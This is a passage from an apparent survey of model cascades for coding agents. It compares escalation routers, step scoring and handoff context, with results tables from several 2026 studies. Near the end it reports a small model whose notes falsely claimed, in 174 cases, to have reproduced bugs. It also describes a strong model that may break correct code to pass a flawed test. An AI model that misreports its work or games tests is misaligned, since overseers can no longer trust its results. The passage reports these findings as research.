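Here escalation did not depend on the grading tests, so the results include the router's mistakes. On HumanEval+, R2V closed only about a third of the gap between the small and the strong model, which means it left many failing attempts with the small model. It did much better on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. But its risk estimates there were off by an average of 16 percentage points, and the test split contains only about 13 different tasks, each repeated with simulated faults such as unreliable tools.

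The cheap model can also propose alternatives to its own actions before it fails. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) use a 4B model to score each action a coding agent proposes. When the score is low, the same agent proposes alternatives and the scorer picks one. This raised MiniMax-M2.7's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 75.5% to 77.2% and cost 9% more, with extra sampling on under 4% of steps.

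Results were worse when MiniMax checked every step by comparing its own proposals. It solved 75.3% at more than three times the baseline cost. In a preliminary trial, checking only the closing steps of each attempt solved 76.6%, while checking every fifth step solved 75.0%. These gains are close to the normal variation between runs, and the cost figures exclude the local scorer. Still, the results suggest that an operator should concentrate extra checks on the decision to submit.

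### What the strong model should see

When a cascade escalates, it can send the strong model the original request alone or include the cheap model's failed attempt. The attempt may contain useful information, such as which file holds the bug, but it may also lead the strong model into the same mistake.

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified with two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. They interrupted the cheap model at seven points and varied what the strong model received. The costs below include the cheap model's work.

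| What the strong model received | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript and edited files | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Cheap model's summary and edited files | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Original task only | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

The cheap models alone solved 60.7% and 58.7% of these issues, so continuing from the full transcript recovered less than half of the strong model's advantage in both pairs. For the Claude models, starting again was both more accurate and cheaper than continuing. For the GPT models, continuing was cheaper but lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. The figures for starting again combine the strong model's normal results with the cost of the abandoned work.

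The interruptions came at set points rather than after a failed check, so some of the inherited work was probably sound. After a failed check, the earlier attempt is more likely to be wrong, which should strengthen the case for a fresh start. The one exception was on the hardest issues, where passing the Claude models less than the full transcript cost less than using Opus from the beginning and recovered 65% to 74% of Opus's advantage, though this result is based on only about 24 issues per comparison.

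In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise in which the strong model can search a log of the earlier run but does not have to read it all. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 61.1% by itself. When it took over from a small Qwen model 30% of the way through the run, it solved 62.8% with the log and 51.3% with the full conversation. When it took over at 75%, it solved 53.1% with the log and 38.9% with the full conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception at the 30% point, solving 73.5% with the full conversation, 70.8% with the log and 68.1% alone, but neither method saved much money there.

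Both teams had more success handing work from the strong model to the cheap one. When Kimi K3 did the first 45% of its usual work and Qwen finished the task, the pair solved 72.6% of the DeepSWE tasks, compared with 73.5% for Kimi alone. The pair cost 61.5% less, counting the local Qwen model as free. This order suits long tasks where the difficult decisions come early. The final version still needs a check because the cheap model writes it.

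A fresh conversation may help even when the model stays the same. In Hudes's experiment, four reasoning attempts without the earlier conversation solved 38 of 47 remaining exercises over two runs, compared with 47 of 74 over three runs that kept it. Hudes considers a modest benefit likely but has too few runs to establish its size. Outside code, *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that earlier wrong answers in a conversation can cause models to make mistakes on questions they had initially answered with confidence.

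Mukunda NS and colleagues make the best case for passing on some context. Their 7B model explores the project and writes roughly a page of notes for a stronger model, without trying to fix the issue itself. The notes list the relevant files, what the 7B model has already tried and a test that should reproduce the bug. On 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Kimi K2.5 solved 149 without the notes and 159 with them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 158 without notes, at more than five times the cost per solved task. A router that chose among four models also reached 159, but it sent all except three tasks to Kimi, so routing gave no improvement beyond that from the notes.

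In a separate comparison on 99 tasks, the notes raised the solve rates of three models by 2 to 5 percentage points and lowered that of the strongest model, GPT-5.2, by 4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The notes were also unreliable before a program checked them. For 249 of the 266 tasks, they included a claim that the small model had reproduced the bug. Mukunda NS and colleagues ran the tests and found that only 50 of these claims were true and 174 were demonstrably false. They removed the false claims before passing the notes to the stronger model, but did not test how much harm those claims would have done.

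A cascade can therefore start the strong model from the original request and add only facts that a program has confirmed, such as the input that caused a crash. He and colleagues do something similar, giving the strong model the error output with a warning not to assume that the first approach was sound. A failed test is riskier to pass on if a language model wrote it. If the test wrongly requires `get_positive([0, 4])` to return `[0, 4]`, a correct program will fail, and the strong model may then make that program wrong in order to pass the test.
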